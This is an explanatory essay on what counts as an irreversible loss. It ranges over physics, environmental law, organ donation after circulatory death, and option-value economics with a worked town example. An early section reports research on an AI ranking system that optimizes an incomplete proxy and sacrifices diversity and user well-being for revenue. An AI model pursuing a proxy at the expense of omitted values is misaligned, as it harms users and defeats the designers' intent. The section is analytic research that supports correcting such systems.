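# Strictly irreversible losses and losses that are costly, slow or only partly reversible

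## Correcting mistakes after noticing them, and what counts as undoing a loss

In ordinary speech, an irreversible loss is one that nobody can put right. Lawmakers and diplomats often use the idea. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development says that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". American law requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed project would involve. Doctors, economists, ecologists and AI researchers also use the word, but with different meanings. Some mean a loss that no one could ever repair, such as a death. Others mean a loss that would cost too much to repair, would take centuries to repair, or could be only partly repaired.

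People often act on an imperfect plan or objective, watch for harm, and revise when they see it. This correct-after-noticing strategy works well enough for recipes, tax rates and most software. Elsewhere, its safety depends on how much damage the mistake does before someone notices it, and on how much of that damage can be repaired.

### An objective with something missing

The designer of an AI system typically gives it an objective, which is a quantity to increase, and a procedure that searches for ways to increase it. The designer nearly always cares about things the objective leaves out. Such an objective is an incomplete proxy, and each valued thing it omits is an unmentioned attribute. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food turned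 to gold too.

Their modern example is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. The company behind it cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take some effort and expense, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. So the company tells the system to increase revenue and engagement quality, and hopes that diversity and well-being will turn out well.

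At first this goes well. But users' attention and screen space are limited, and once the easy gains are gone, the system can raise revenue further only by taking attention and space from something else. It takes them from diversity and well-being, which aren't in its objective. A weak optimizer might stall while plenty of both remained, but a strong one continues as long as any exchange, however lopsided, yields a little more revenue. Eventually the company is giving up the last of the diversity, which it values highly, for a little income that it hardly needs. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked through the example, total value to the company rose, levelled off and then dropped quickly. It ended below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes they put in the objective.

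Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective as the system runs. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and either switches the system off or gives it a new objective based on whatever matters most at that moment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this produces steady improvement, as long as the system does not change the world too quickly for people to react.

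Revising a system's objective can halt a loss or repair it. If the new objective includes diversity, the system stops sacrificing diversity and may also work to restore it. Halting a loss requires only that something is left to save, but repair requires that somebody can undo the loss. Both look feasible for a ranking of posts, since the company can change the ranking overnight, though it is less clear whether users who left in disgust will return. Suppose instead that a system's objective was to maximize this year's catch, with no mention of the fish stock. If the system took the last breeding pair before anyone checked, even a flawless new objective could not save or restore the stock.

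So the remedy seems to work only if people can undo the losses, at least where a lot of harm can happen between checks. How strict this requirement is depends on what "undo" means.

### Why the word needs parameters

No loss could meet the requirement if it were taken literally. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone for good. A couple who marry and then divorce, however easily, will still have been married for those years. On Sunstein's account, whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, and every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description. One can just as easily claim the opposite, that nothing is irreversible, because someone with unlimited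 time, energy and knowledge could rebuild anything.

In *Irreversible loss*, the political theorist Spiekermann (2022) takes up the objection that irreversibility is an empty notion because it applies to every loss or to none, and offers a conception meant to escape it. The objection proves less than it appears to. The direction of time prevents Jones from having that same afternoon again, but it doesn't prevent Jones from doing the neglected work tomorrow, and the work was presumably what mattered. People who regret the loss of a forest want a forest to stand there again, and few of them want to relive the year before it was cut down. They want to know whether someone can bring about a state of affairs sufficiently like the one that is gone. The answer depends on five parameters: the baseline, who does the undoing, by what means and at what cost, within what period, and how close the result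 must come to the baseline.

The baseline is the state to which a loss is compared and to which restoration would return. It might be the way things were before the damage or the way they would have been by now without it, and these can differ. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions from the scientific literature, including two from climate research that use different baselines. Kim and colleagues ask whether the climate can return to its initial state. Schwinger and colleagues ask whether a world that emitted too much carbon dioxide and later removed the excess would come to have the same climate as a world with the same total emissions but no excess along the way. Because the comparison world has also warmed, a climate could count as restored by the second test while remaining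 much hotter than it was at the start.

People also disagree, often without noticing, about who or what must be able to undo a loss. The glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, count only recovery through "natural processes". On that definition, a lake that would need five hundred years to clear itself is irreversibly polluted, even if engineers could clean it in five years. Buhr and colleagues quote a stricter definition from soil research, under which a change is irreversible only if it resists both natural recovery and human clean-up. People and institutions also differ in what they can undo. A village may have no way to replace its eroded farmland, while a national government could do it out of one year's budget.

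The means of restoration and its price should be considered together, since a bigger budget buys better tools. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question about a damaged place is what it would cost to return it to its original state. The cost may be modest or prohibitive, and sometimes restoration is impossible at any cost. The available means also change over time. Buhr and colleagues mention "de-extinction" technologies, whose promoters claim that they could bring back extinct species. Anyone who calls a loss reversible ought to specify whether they mean with tools that exist today or with tools that someone might invent.

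The horizon is the time within which recovery must happen to count for the decision at hand. Two editions of the IPCC glossary can classify the same loss differently because they compare recovery time with different things. Suppose loggers clear a forest in ten years and it needs eighty to grow back. The Fifth Assessment Report's glossary compares recovery time with the time the damage took, so the change is irreversible, since eighty years is much longer than ten. The Sixth Assessment Report's glossary uses "the time scale of interest" instead, so the clearing is reversible for a planner who looks two centuries ahead but irreversible for one who looks thirty years ahead. Buhr and colleagues also found two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000.

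Whether a loss has been undone also depends on how close the result must come to the baseline. Schwinger and colleagues set a numerical tolerance, under which a feature of the climate is back once its average lies within the range of the comparison world's own natural fluctuations. Most losses can't be judged so precisely. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when something can be done but "it is not enough", and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. A timber firm may be satisfied with any stand of trees of the right height, but someone whose grandparents are buried under the old trees will want more and might not accept any replacement. The residual loss is whatever is still missing when restoration has gone as far as it can.

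### How researchers use the word

Few authors state all five parameters, and different disciplines use different defaults. The philosopher Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. For each sense, Manson asks what sort of thing the term applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or carries a value judgment.

Irreversibility began as a scientific concept in thermodynamics in the second half of the nineteenth century. Physicists tied it to entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Buhr and colleagues explain that irreversibility in this sense is the normal condition of matter, and that complete reversibility is unattainable in the real world. The term doesn't imply that anything bad has happened. In medicine, it usually has a practical meaning. A doctor who calls a patient's hearing loss irreversible means that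 no available treatment will restore the hearing, and would stop using the word if a treatment appeared. Economists, in the usage that Sunstein describes, call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot recover the money, and reversible when the investor can, as with money in a bank account. Spending on an advertising campaign is irreversible, and spending on an office computer is partly irreversible because the computer resells for much less than it cost.

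The same event can be irreversible in one of these senses and reversible in another. Melting an ice cube is irreversible to a physicist, even though anyone with a freezer can make another. Building a factory is irreversible to an economist because the money spent can't be recovered, even if the owner could demolish the factory and restore the meadow underneath. Of the three senses, the medical one best fits the strategy of correcting mistakes after noticing them, because it concerns what people can do about a harm with the means they have.

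Environmental scientists often warn of irreversible change, but Buhr and colleagues found that most articles that rely on the concept do not define it. They searched three databases for work on environmental change caused by people and screened the full text of 996 articles. In 91 of these, irreversibility or reversibility had a key role in the argument, the rationale or the results, and 74.7% of the 91 gave no definition. So few articles qualified partly because the search was generous in including papers on "tipping points", and 267 of the 996 did not contain the terms at all. The missing definitions are harder to explain. Buhr and colleagues allow that specialists may share an unstated meaning, but that is little help to a reader from another field or an official who has to act on the finding. Another 319 articles used the terms only in passing, and more than a third of these contained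 a warning, where "irreversible" may mean little more than "very bad".

Buhr and colleagues also found that the literature uses "irreversible" in both a relative and a categorical sense. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible in relation to human concerns. For instance, it might not reverse within a human timescale but could do so over a longer period. In the categorical sense, no reversal is possible, technically or in principle. At least one group of authors needed both senses in one article and resorted to the phrase "permanently irreversible".

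The division is useful, but the categorical side is less strict than it sounds. Buhr and colleagues list extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution as examples, yet people can surely clean polluted water sometimes. They also grant that if de-extinction worked, even the reversibility of extinction would depend partly on technology and human motivation. The relative side is too broad, since it groups a loss that lasts for centuries with one that a government could repair next year if it found the money. Someone who hopes to correct mistakes after noticing them would respond very differently to those two losses.

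### Four degrees of loss, and one forest

A finer division has four degrees. To illustrate all four, suppose a company clears an old forest from a hillside and later regrets it.

In one version of the story, a species of frog lived only in this forest, and nobody kept even a tissue sample. The frog's extinction is plausibly a strictly irreversible loss, meaning one that no agent could undo by any means, at any price, in any length of time.

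In a version of the case without the frog, rain washes the soil into the sea after the felling. Sunstein notes that people can restore even lost forests. They could restore this one by terracing the slope, trucking in new soil and replanting every species from stock that survives elsewhere, but the bill would exceed the income of the whole region. This loss is prohibitively costly, meaning that somebody could undo it, but only at a price that nobody can pay or that exceeds the value of what they would regain.

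If the soil holds and healthy forest borders the clearing, the hillside may recover without human help. Seeds blow in, animals follow, and after four hundred years the forest is as it was, though neither the people who ordered the felling nor their grandchildren will live to see it. This is a slow-recovery loss, which time or effort can fully reverse, but only over generations or longer.

Suppose the company instead replants at once. Within a few decades, the town below has a wood with shade, timber and songbirds, but no giant trees, and much of the old undergrowth never returns. The loss is partly restorable, meaning that people can afterwards have only a degraded version of the original or a substitute for it.

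These labels don't measure how bad a loss is. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which hardly anyone misses, whereas a loss with a slow recovery could harm ten generations. One event can also cause losses that fall under different labels. A real clearing might wipe out the frog, strip the upper slope of its soil and leave the lower slope to regrow by itself. "The loss of the forest" would then refer to several losses, reversible to different degrees, and the company could correct only some of them.

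## Losses that nothing can undo

The frog that vanished with its forest was plausibly a strictly irreversible loss, one that no agent could ever undo. Losses can be strictly irreversible for different reasons. Some are past events, which nothing later can alter. The second law of thermodynamics rules out certain reversals. Restoration may depend on information that no longer exists, as with the frog, or nobody may be left to restore what was lost.

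### Pain that has already happened

Suppose a patient spends a night in agony because a nurse forgot the morphine. In the morning the nurse apologises and gives the drug, and the patient soon feels well. No treatment or payment can change the fact that the patient spent the night in pain. Even a drug that erased the memory would only spare the patient from recalling it.

Most regrets are about something that could in principle exist again, such as a felled forest. With pain, the event itself was bad, and nothing that happens later can undo it. So the fact that the past cannot be changed makes a loss strictly irreversible only when the event itself was what mattered, as with suffering or a parent missing a child's first steps.

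### What physicists mean by "irreversible"

People often explain why broken things stay broken by citing the second law of thermodynamics, commonly stated as the rule that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Uffink's *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* shows that physicists have never agreed on what the law states, and distinguishes three ideas that are all called irreversibility.

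One sense of irreversibility is time-asymmetry, which concerns the laws of a theory. Uffink imagines a censor who bans any film that shows a violation of those laws. The theory is time-symmetric if the censor always gives the same verdict on a film and its reverse. Classical mechanics is time-symmetric. For example, a reversed film of the solar system shows the planets circling the other way, which the theory allows even though the sun never rises in the west. A process is irreversible in this sense if the reversed film would violate the theory's laws.

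In another sense, called irrecoverability, a process is irreversible if nothing can lead from its end state back to its starting state. Uffink's examples include ageing, wear and tear, and erosion. The recovery need not retrace the original steps, but it must be complete. The physicist Max Planck, who considered irrecoverability the essence of the second law of thermodynamics, insisted that the surroundings must recover too, including every device used in the process.

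Physicists and chemists also call a process reversible when it runs so slowly and gently that the system stays close to equilibrium throughout. Uffink (2006), in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*, compares this to moving a brimful cup of tea without spilling any. But a slow process can't always be undone. Uffink gives the example of an electrical condenser that discharges through a high resistance. However slow the discharge is, nobody can fully undo it.

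Irrecoverability is the idea that matters to someone who has lost something. Planck's version counts a loss as recoverable only if everything else can be restored too, which is more than most people want. They would be happy to get the thing back even if recovering it used a little fuel.

### Gas in a box

Suppose a wall confines some air to the left half of a sealed one-litre box. If someone removes the wall, the air spreads through the whole box and never gathers on the left again by itself.

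Classical thermodynamics describes the gas without reference to its molecules and rules out its return. (Which of its laws rules this out is disputed. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) describes an argument by Brown and Uffink that the one-way character of thermodynamics is more fundamental than the second law.) But the mechanical laws that govern the molecules' motion are time-symmetric. The physicist Josef Loschmidt observed that for every motion in which the gas spreads out, mechanics also allows the reverse motion, in which it gathers. Lord Kelvin discussed bringing this about by knocking the molecules back with "molecular cricket bats".

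So the return would break no law of motion. It doesn't happen, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have all the molecules on the left. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the chance of finding one particular molecule on the left is 1/2, the chance for two is 1/4, and the chance for N is (1/2)^N. To get a sense of the waiting times, we can assume that the molecules shuffle into a new arrangement a billion times a second.

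| Molecules in the box | Chance that all are on the left | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 80 | 1 in 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A litre of air at ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The chance of finding them all in the left half of their container is one in a number with about 7.5 billion trillion digits. Each extra molecule halves the chance, so their return to that half never becomes logically impossible, but it becomes so improbable that nobody should ever expect to see it. The same is true of a quantum fluctuation that put a burned town back together. Such chances don't make a loss reversible, because the strict definition is about what an agent could do, and waiting for this kind of luck is not a way of doing anything.

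However, a piston can push the air back in a second. Halving the volume of a litre of air at ordinary pressure and constant temperature takes at least 70 joules of work, about as much as lifting a seven-kilogram weight by one metre. The air is then back where it started, but the room is very slightly warmer. The second law rules out only the complete recovery Planck had in mind, in which the work is returned and the room is as cool as before.

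For most losses, then, the law requires only that restoration use up some energy, and the amount can be tiny. People cannot get back the usable energy itself. They can remake burned fuel only by using up more energy from somewhere else. While the sun shines, that is mostly a question of how much energy it takes. In a universe that had run down completely, no usable energy would be left, and every loss would be strictly irreversible.

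### Lost information and missing restorers

Suppose a fire destroys the only copy of a poem, and the poet is dead. Extra money or energy would not bring the poem back, because nobody knows which words to write. If it filled one page of 1,800 characters, using only 26 letters and spaces, the number of possible pages has 2,577 digits. A machine with unlimited time could print them all, including the original, but it would also print every version with one word changed, and no reader could tell which was the original.

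Similarly, the DNA of the frog's living relatives would narrow down what its own DNA might have been, but would not determine it. Even "de-extinction" technologies cannot copy a genome that nobody preserved.

The burned poem is almost certainly a strict loss, though this is slightly less certain than it is for past pain, because the fire may only have scattered the information. Uffink notes that some physicists call a process reversible when each later state corresponds to exactly one earlier state. If the world works like that, the exact state of the ash, smoke and light after the fire still determines what the page said. James Clerk Maxwell wrote that the idea of dissipated energy would never occur to a being who could trace every molecule and "seize it at the right moment", and perhaps such a being could also read the poem in the smoke. But some of the light from the fire escaped into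 space, and nothing can overtake it, so nobody who set out after the fire could collect the whole record. It is hard to say whether the rest would be enough to recover the poem.

The lack of anyone able to undo a loss is a different kind of obstacle, because it lies outside the damaged thing. The poem might survive in a vault after everyone who could read its script has died. Egyptian hieroglyphs were in roughly this position for some fourteen centuries, until scholars deciphered them in the 1820s. Such a loss is strictly irreversible only if no one capable of undoing it ever appears again.

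### When a stopped heart means death

Sometimes a loss lasts because the people who could undo it decide not to. This possibility has caused decades of argument about the definition of death.

Most American states define death using the word "irreversible". Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1981, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain have irreversibly stopped. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, counts thirty-seven states that have adopted the Act. She argues that its drafters avoided the philosophical question of how the two criteria are related in order to win broad support.

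The wording matters a great deal for organ donation after circulatory death. Doctors withdraw life support from a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery. Once the heart stops, they wait, typically for five minutes, to make sure it doesn't restart by itself. They then declare the patient dead, and surgeons remove the organs. Surgeons must wait for the declaration because the "dead donor rule" forbids them to take vital organs from the living. In the United States, the number of such donors rose from 943 in 2010 (12% of all deceased donors) to 7,283 in 2024 (43%), according to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the country's transplant system (OPTN, 2026).

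But after five minutes, doctors could sometimes still restart the circulation. The neurologist James Bernat therefore distinguishes "irreversible" from "permanent". *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* explains that a function is irreversibly lost if no known technology can restore it, and permanently lost if it will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. An irreversible loss is always permanent, but a permanent loss might be one that doctors could reverse and have decided not to.

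Bernat bases his case for permanence on what doctors already do. At an ordinary deathbed, nobody tries to prove that the heart could not be restarted. According to *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), doctors test only for permanence because they know that irreversibility will follow quickly and inevitably. In *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD*, Bernat concedes to the philosopher Don Marquis that, strictly speaking, these donors are "not unequivocally dead" until the loss is irreversible. But he points out that the Act defers to accepted medical standards, and argues that those standards require only permanence.

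Critics reply that death is a state of the body from which nobody returns. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* argues that this conception of death is incompatible with taking organs a few minutes after the heart stops. Permanence also depends on what other people intend. If two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago and their bodies are in exactly the same condition, but a team is about to revive one successfully and the other had refused resuscitation, only the second is dead by the permanence standard. That is an odd result if death is a biological fact. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* notes that defenders of the practice almost always admit that the loss is not strictly irreversible when the organs are taken, and ask for a weaker reading of "irreversible".

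Irreversibility can also be defined more weakly. An article in Health Care Ethics USA, a journal of the Catholic Health Association, draws on Aristotle and Aquinas's distinction between a thing's active potential and its passive capacity to be changed. One could then call a heart irreversibly stopped once it can no longer restart itself, even if a machine could still restart it.

The critics seem right about the word "irreversible", but their standard would be hard to apply. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* reports that consciousness and measurable brain activity disappear within 30 seconds of an abrupt loss of circulation, but that nobody knows how long circulation must have stopped before reviving the brain is impossible in every case. Doctors who had to wait for irreversibility would therefore not know how long to wait.

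### Donors whose blood flows again

A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), has sharpened the dispute. Minutes after the donor is declared dead, surgeons block the arteries that supply the head, then use a pump to send warm, oxygenated blood through the organs to keep them from deteriorating.

Surgeons who use normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) are about to restore the donor's circulation, so it is hard to describe that circulation as something nobody will restore. UNOS (2024), the nonprofit that has long managed American organ matching, concluded in an ethics paper that it was unclear whether NRP complied with the dead donor rule. The donor might meet the criteria for death when declared dead and stop meeting them once blood flowed again. The American College of Physicians wants the practice to stop.

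Turan (2025) defends the procedure in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*. He argues that nobody can bring these patients back to life after the five-minute wait, and that a doctor who knows this can't intend to resuscitate them. That may settle what the doctors intend, but it doesn't fully answer the College's other point, that surgeons would have no need to block the arteries if they were sure the brain could not recover. Turan himself recommends monitoring the brain and stopping the procedure at any sign of morally relevant activity.

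Many defenders of NRP now apply the permanence standard to the brain instead of the circulation. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, including Bernat, surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries for *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (2026), counting 75% agreement as consensus. The panel agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function, and that restarting the circulation elsewhere is acceptable if surgeons keep blood from reviving the brain. It also endorsed a wait of at least five minutes. In one large study that the article cites, the latest spontaneous restart came after 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The panel agreed that a clinical examination should follow the wait, but did not agree on what the examination should include or on a definition for every country to adopt.

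On this approach, the donor's death is permanent partly because surgeons block the arteries to the brain, so it matters whether the blockage holds. *Thoraco-abdominal normothermic regional perfusion does not restore cerebral blood flow* reports no blood flow inside the skull and no electrical activity in the brain in nine pigs whose vessels were tied off. In human donors, however, OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) warns of verified but extremely rare cases in which blood reached the brain. The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan, who first reported such cases to the government, says in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that teams have seen "signs of life".

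On November 6, 2026, the network's board approved the first national policy on NRP, which takes effect on December 6. The policy calls for surgeons to both clamp the blocked vessels and cut openings in them, so that any blood that leaks past the clamp drains away. Morgan and other critics told NPR that most surgeons already do both, and that the policy does not settle whether the donors are dead.

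American law still requires the loss of function to be irreversible before a person can be declared dead. Clinton recounts that an attempt to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act began in 2020 and was paused indefinitely in 2023. Medical opinion has nonetheless changed. *cDCDD and Heart Procurement*, a French critical care perspective, describes a broad international consensus that defines death by the permanent rather than irreversible loss of brain function.

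### Pig brains four hours after death

Even Bernat's "irreversible" is weaker than the strict definition, because it means only that known technology cannot reverse the loss, and technology improves. In 2019, for example, Vrselja and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had restored some functions of pig brains four hours after death.

The researchers removed each brain from the skull and connected its main arteries to a system called BrainEx. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* likens the system to a heart-lung machine combined with a dialysis machine. For six hours it pumped an artificial blood substitute through the brain at body temperature, in pulses like a heartbeat. The fluid contained oxygen-carrying haemoglobin and chemicals that protect cells from dying, but no blood cells.

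Circulation returned to the small vessels, which again responded to stimulation. The brains consumed energy, fewer cells died, and the tissue kept its structure. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* adds that the researchers found synaptic activity (signalling between nerve cells), but only in a small number of cells that they tested outside the brain. They monitored electrical activity throughout and found no coordinated activity in the brain as a whole. According to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, this ruled out any recovery of consciousness.

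The experiment showed that doctors could reasonably consider some losses in the brain final four hours after death when they were not, though it did not bring a pig back to life or show that anyone could. A doctor who called those losses irreversible in 2018 would have been right in the medical sense, since no available treatment could reverse them. The doctor would have been wrong in the strict sense, because a pig's brain four hours after death was in the same condition in 2018 as in 2019, when researchers had better equipment.

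Uffink distinguishes several senses in which a process may be possible: a theory allows it, the actual world contains the means for it, or those means are available to us. Nineteenth-century physicists such as Planck used the second sense, and they included forces and materials that nobody had yet discovered. When doctors call a loss irreversible, they usually mean that we cannot reverse it at present. The categorical sense of "irreversible" that Buhr and colleagues found in environmental research does not distinguish such losses from strictly irreversible ones, which no future invention could reverse.

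Better equipment will not save everyone, however. A brain that has decayed or burned has lost the fine structure that, as far as anyone knows, held the person's memories and character. The death is then strictly irreversible, for the same reason as the loss of the poem. It probably becomes so sometime between the last heartbeat and the destruction of that structure, but nobody knows exactly when.

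### Everyday losses

Many losses that people call irreversible are not strictly so. Someone who spills milk can mop the floor and buy another bottle. A large enough deep-sea search could in principle recover a wedding ring from the bottom of the Atlantic. A smashed vase is harder to restore, but its pieces still exist, and a skilled enough restorer could in principle put every grain back.

Many ordinary losses are strictly irreversible. If someone wipes a phone that held the only recording of a grandmother's voice, and new data overwrites the recording, no technician can ever recover it. A man who misses his sister's wedding will still have missed it even if she holds a second party for him. Nothing can undo an afternoon of toothache either, or bring back a recipe that only the cook knew once the cook has died.

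Larger losses usually combine reversible and irreversible parts. After a house fire, a family can rebuild the walls and replace the furniture, perhaps to a better standard than before, but they can't recover letters that nobody had copied or undo the hour they spent in the street not knowing whether everyone had got out.

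## Losses that could be undone but cost too much

Searching the bottom of the Atlantic for a lost wedding ring would cost far more than the ring is worth, so its owner will almost certainly never see it again. For most practical purposes, this loss is the same as a strictly irreversible one.

Economists faced this problem as soon as they began to write about irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) call an action irreversible if reversing it would be infinitely costly, but add that many merely expensive reversals raise the same problem. Their example, as Sunstein retells it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging.

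The French economist Claude Henry used a different definition in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which counts a decision as irreversible if it greatly narrows people's later choices for a long time. His example is a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. By this definition, a loss can be irreversible even if it is cheap to restore what was lost. If a forest needs a century to regrow, nobody can choose to have a mature forest there in the meantime. Both definitions are looser than the strict one because these economists wanted to know when a possible loss should change a decision, and a loss doesn't have to be final to do that.

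In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalls that when he and John Krutilla argued in the 1970s that irreversibility mattered, colleagues usually replied that the concept was an "empty box". Critics claimed that nothing is truly irreversible and that people could always find something else to enjoy instead. Fisher and Krutilla answered that demolishing a dam does not bring back the valley, because the waterlogged banks may have slid into the reservoir and silt may have buried the valley floor. The cost of demolition is therefore much lower than the cost of undoing the dam's effects.

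### What makes a price too high

"Too expensive" can mean that nobody has the money, or that the repair is worth less than it costs. People also say it about repairs they could afford and would benefit from, but don't want to pay for.

Suppose a mine poisons the groundwater under a poor district, and cleaning it would cost more than the district earns in fifty years. Clean water may well be worth that much to the residents and their descendants, but they can't raise the money. Undoing a loss like this can quickly become affordable if a richer government helps pay or someone invents a cheaper filter. Few single losses are so large that no government or group of governments could pay to undo them.

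A billionaire could pay to search for the ring, but even its owner would probably rather have the money. For larger losses, whether restoration is worth the cost depends on whose gains are counted. Restoring a wetland may cost a company more than the few thousand dollars' worth of duck shooting it regains, but far less than the millions of dollars' worth of flood protection that towns downstream regain.

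Suppose that a city could easily afford to remove an unwanted motorway and that residents would gain far more than the removal costs, but every mayor leaves the job to the next one. The motorway may stand forever, but the loss is not prohibitively costly to undo. It is only permanent in Bernat's sense, like the stopped heart that doctors have decided not to restart.

At least one American court has taken this reluctance seriously. Sunstein describes a 1989 case about a federal agency that had started work without the environmental study the law requires. Officials can still stop a project if a later study turns out badly, but Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, thought them less likely to abandon one that was nearly finished than one they had only begun, partly because people have an instinct against tearing down what they have built. He concluded that judges should consider this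 risk when deciding whether to halt the work until the study is ready.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and might be in millions of dollars, already adjusted for delay. A town owns a wild site. If it develops the site now, it earns 10 at once and another 30 later. If it waits, it earns nothing at first, but it later learns whether the wild site is worth 60 or 10, which are equally likely. It can still develop the site then and earn the later 30.

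If nobody can undo the development, developing now yields 10 + 30 = 40. Keeping the site wild for good yields 60 or 10, an average of 35, so an official who compared only these two plans would develop. The town can also wait until it learns what the wild site is worth. If the site is worth 60, the town keeps it wild, and if it is worth 10, the town develops it and earns 30. Waiting yields an average of 45, which is better than developing now.

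Now suppose that the town can undo the development at a cost c. If it develops now and the wild site would have been worth only 10, it keeps the development and earns its 30. If the wild site would have been worth 60, the town can either keep the 30 or pay c to get the 60. So developing now is worth

10 + ½ × 30 + ½ × (the larger of 30 and 60 − c),

which is the same as 25 plus half the larger of 30 and 60 − c.

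| Cost of undoing (c) | Would the town pay it if the wild site were worth 60? | Developing now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 55 | 45 | Develop |
| 10 | Yes | 50 | 45 | Develop |
| 20 | Yes | 45 | 45 | Either |
| 26 | Yes | 42 | 45 | Wait |
| 30 | Either way | 40 | 45 | Wait |
| 100 | No | 40 | 45 | Wait |
| Infinite | No | 40 | 45 | Wait |

If undoing costs less than 20, the town should develop now and undo the development if it proves to be a mistake. If undoing costs between 20 and 30, the town should wait. If it had already developed the site by mistake, undoing the damage would still be worth the cost, but the repair is too expensive to justify developing now and relying on it. The advantage of waiting grows from 0 at a cost of 20 to 5 at a cost of 30.

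At 30, the cost equals what the town would regain, which is the difference between 60 and 30. The town would never pay more than that, so any higher cost affects the decision exactly as a strictly irreversible loss would. This supports what Arrow and Fisher say about reversals that are merely expensive. The two losses could still differ afterwards, because if somebody unexpectedly finds a cheap way to restore the site, the town can use it only if the loss wasn't strictly irreversible.

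The same arithmetic applies to a town that can't or won't pay. If undoing costs 10 but the town will have only 5 to spend, developing now is worth 40, the same as if undoing were impossible. If the town will have the money but may refuse to spend it, developing now is worth 40 plus 10 times the chance that it spends the money. The town should then develop only if its future council is more likely than not to pay. Breyer's worry about half-finished projects would enter the calculation here.

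People often don't know in advance whether they will be able to undo a development. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, concludes that they should then develop less than if they were sure they could undo it, and less still as the chance of being stuck rises. The town's choice is all-or-nothing, so it has a single threshold. If undoing the development will turn out to be either free or impossible, the town should wait once the chance that it is impossible exceeds two-thirds.

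### Option value and quasi-option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists measure the value of waiting in two main ways, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how they differ. If nobody can undo the town's development, the two measures give 10 and 5.

Quasi-option value, a concept from the work of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and the economist Michael Hanemann, is what learning is worth to someone who has decided to wait. If the town waits and learns, it gets 45. If it waited and learned nothing, it would choose by averages and keep the site wild, which is worth 35, rather than develop it late, which is worth 30. The quasi-option value is therefore 45 − 35 = 10.

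The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck instead compare the best result for a town that can wait and learn (45) with the best result for a town that must develop now or never (40), so their option value is 5.

Either figure leads to the right decision if the town uses it properly. Adding the quasi-option value of 10 to the 35 from preservation gives 45, which is more than the 40 from developing at once. But the town should pay at most 5 to keep its options open, not the full quasi-option value of 10. If it paid 7, for example, it would end up with 38, which is less than it would get by developing at once.

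The terminology varies as well. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses "quasi-option value" for the quantity that comes to 5 here, so anyone comparing estimates should check the formula behind them. The chapter also explains that this value measures how much the decision improves when people take the chance to learn into account, and is not an extra benefit of a forest to list beside timber and recreation.

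### When waiting is a mistake

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that with most investments the investor can delay spending the money but can't recover it afterward, and that this combination makes waiting valuable. If a decision can't be delayed, its option value is irrelevant.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the town must also learn something useful in the meantime. If it would learn nothing, waiting is worth 35 and the town should develop at once. Sometimes a decision-maker can learn more only by making an irreversible commitment, and then the argument for waiting can fail. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers such cases, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

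If development is final, the prospect of learning more favours preservation, which economists call the irreversibility effect. This effect can also fail when undoing development is cheap. Mäler shows that it no longer holds in general once people can restore a site at a fixed price per unit. The town's figures help to explain why. Suppose undoing costs 8. If no news is coming, developing now is worth 40 and preserving 35, a lead of 5. If news is coming, developing now is worth 51 and waiting 45, a lead of 6. The prospect of news slightly strengthens the case for developing because a town that has already developed can also respond to what it learns. With these numbers, this is true whenever undoing costs more than 0 but less than 10. Above 10, the prospect of news favours waiting.

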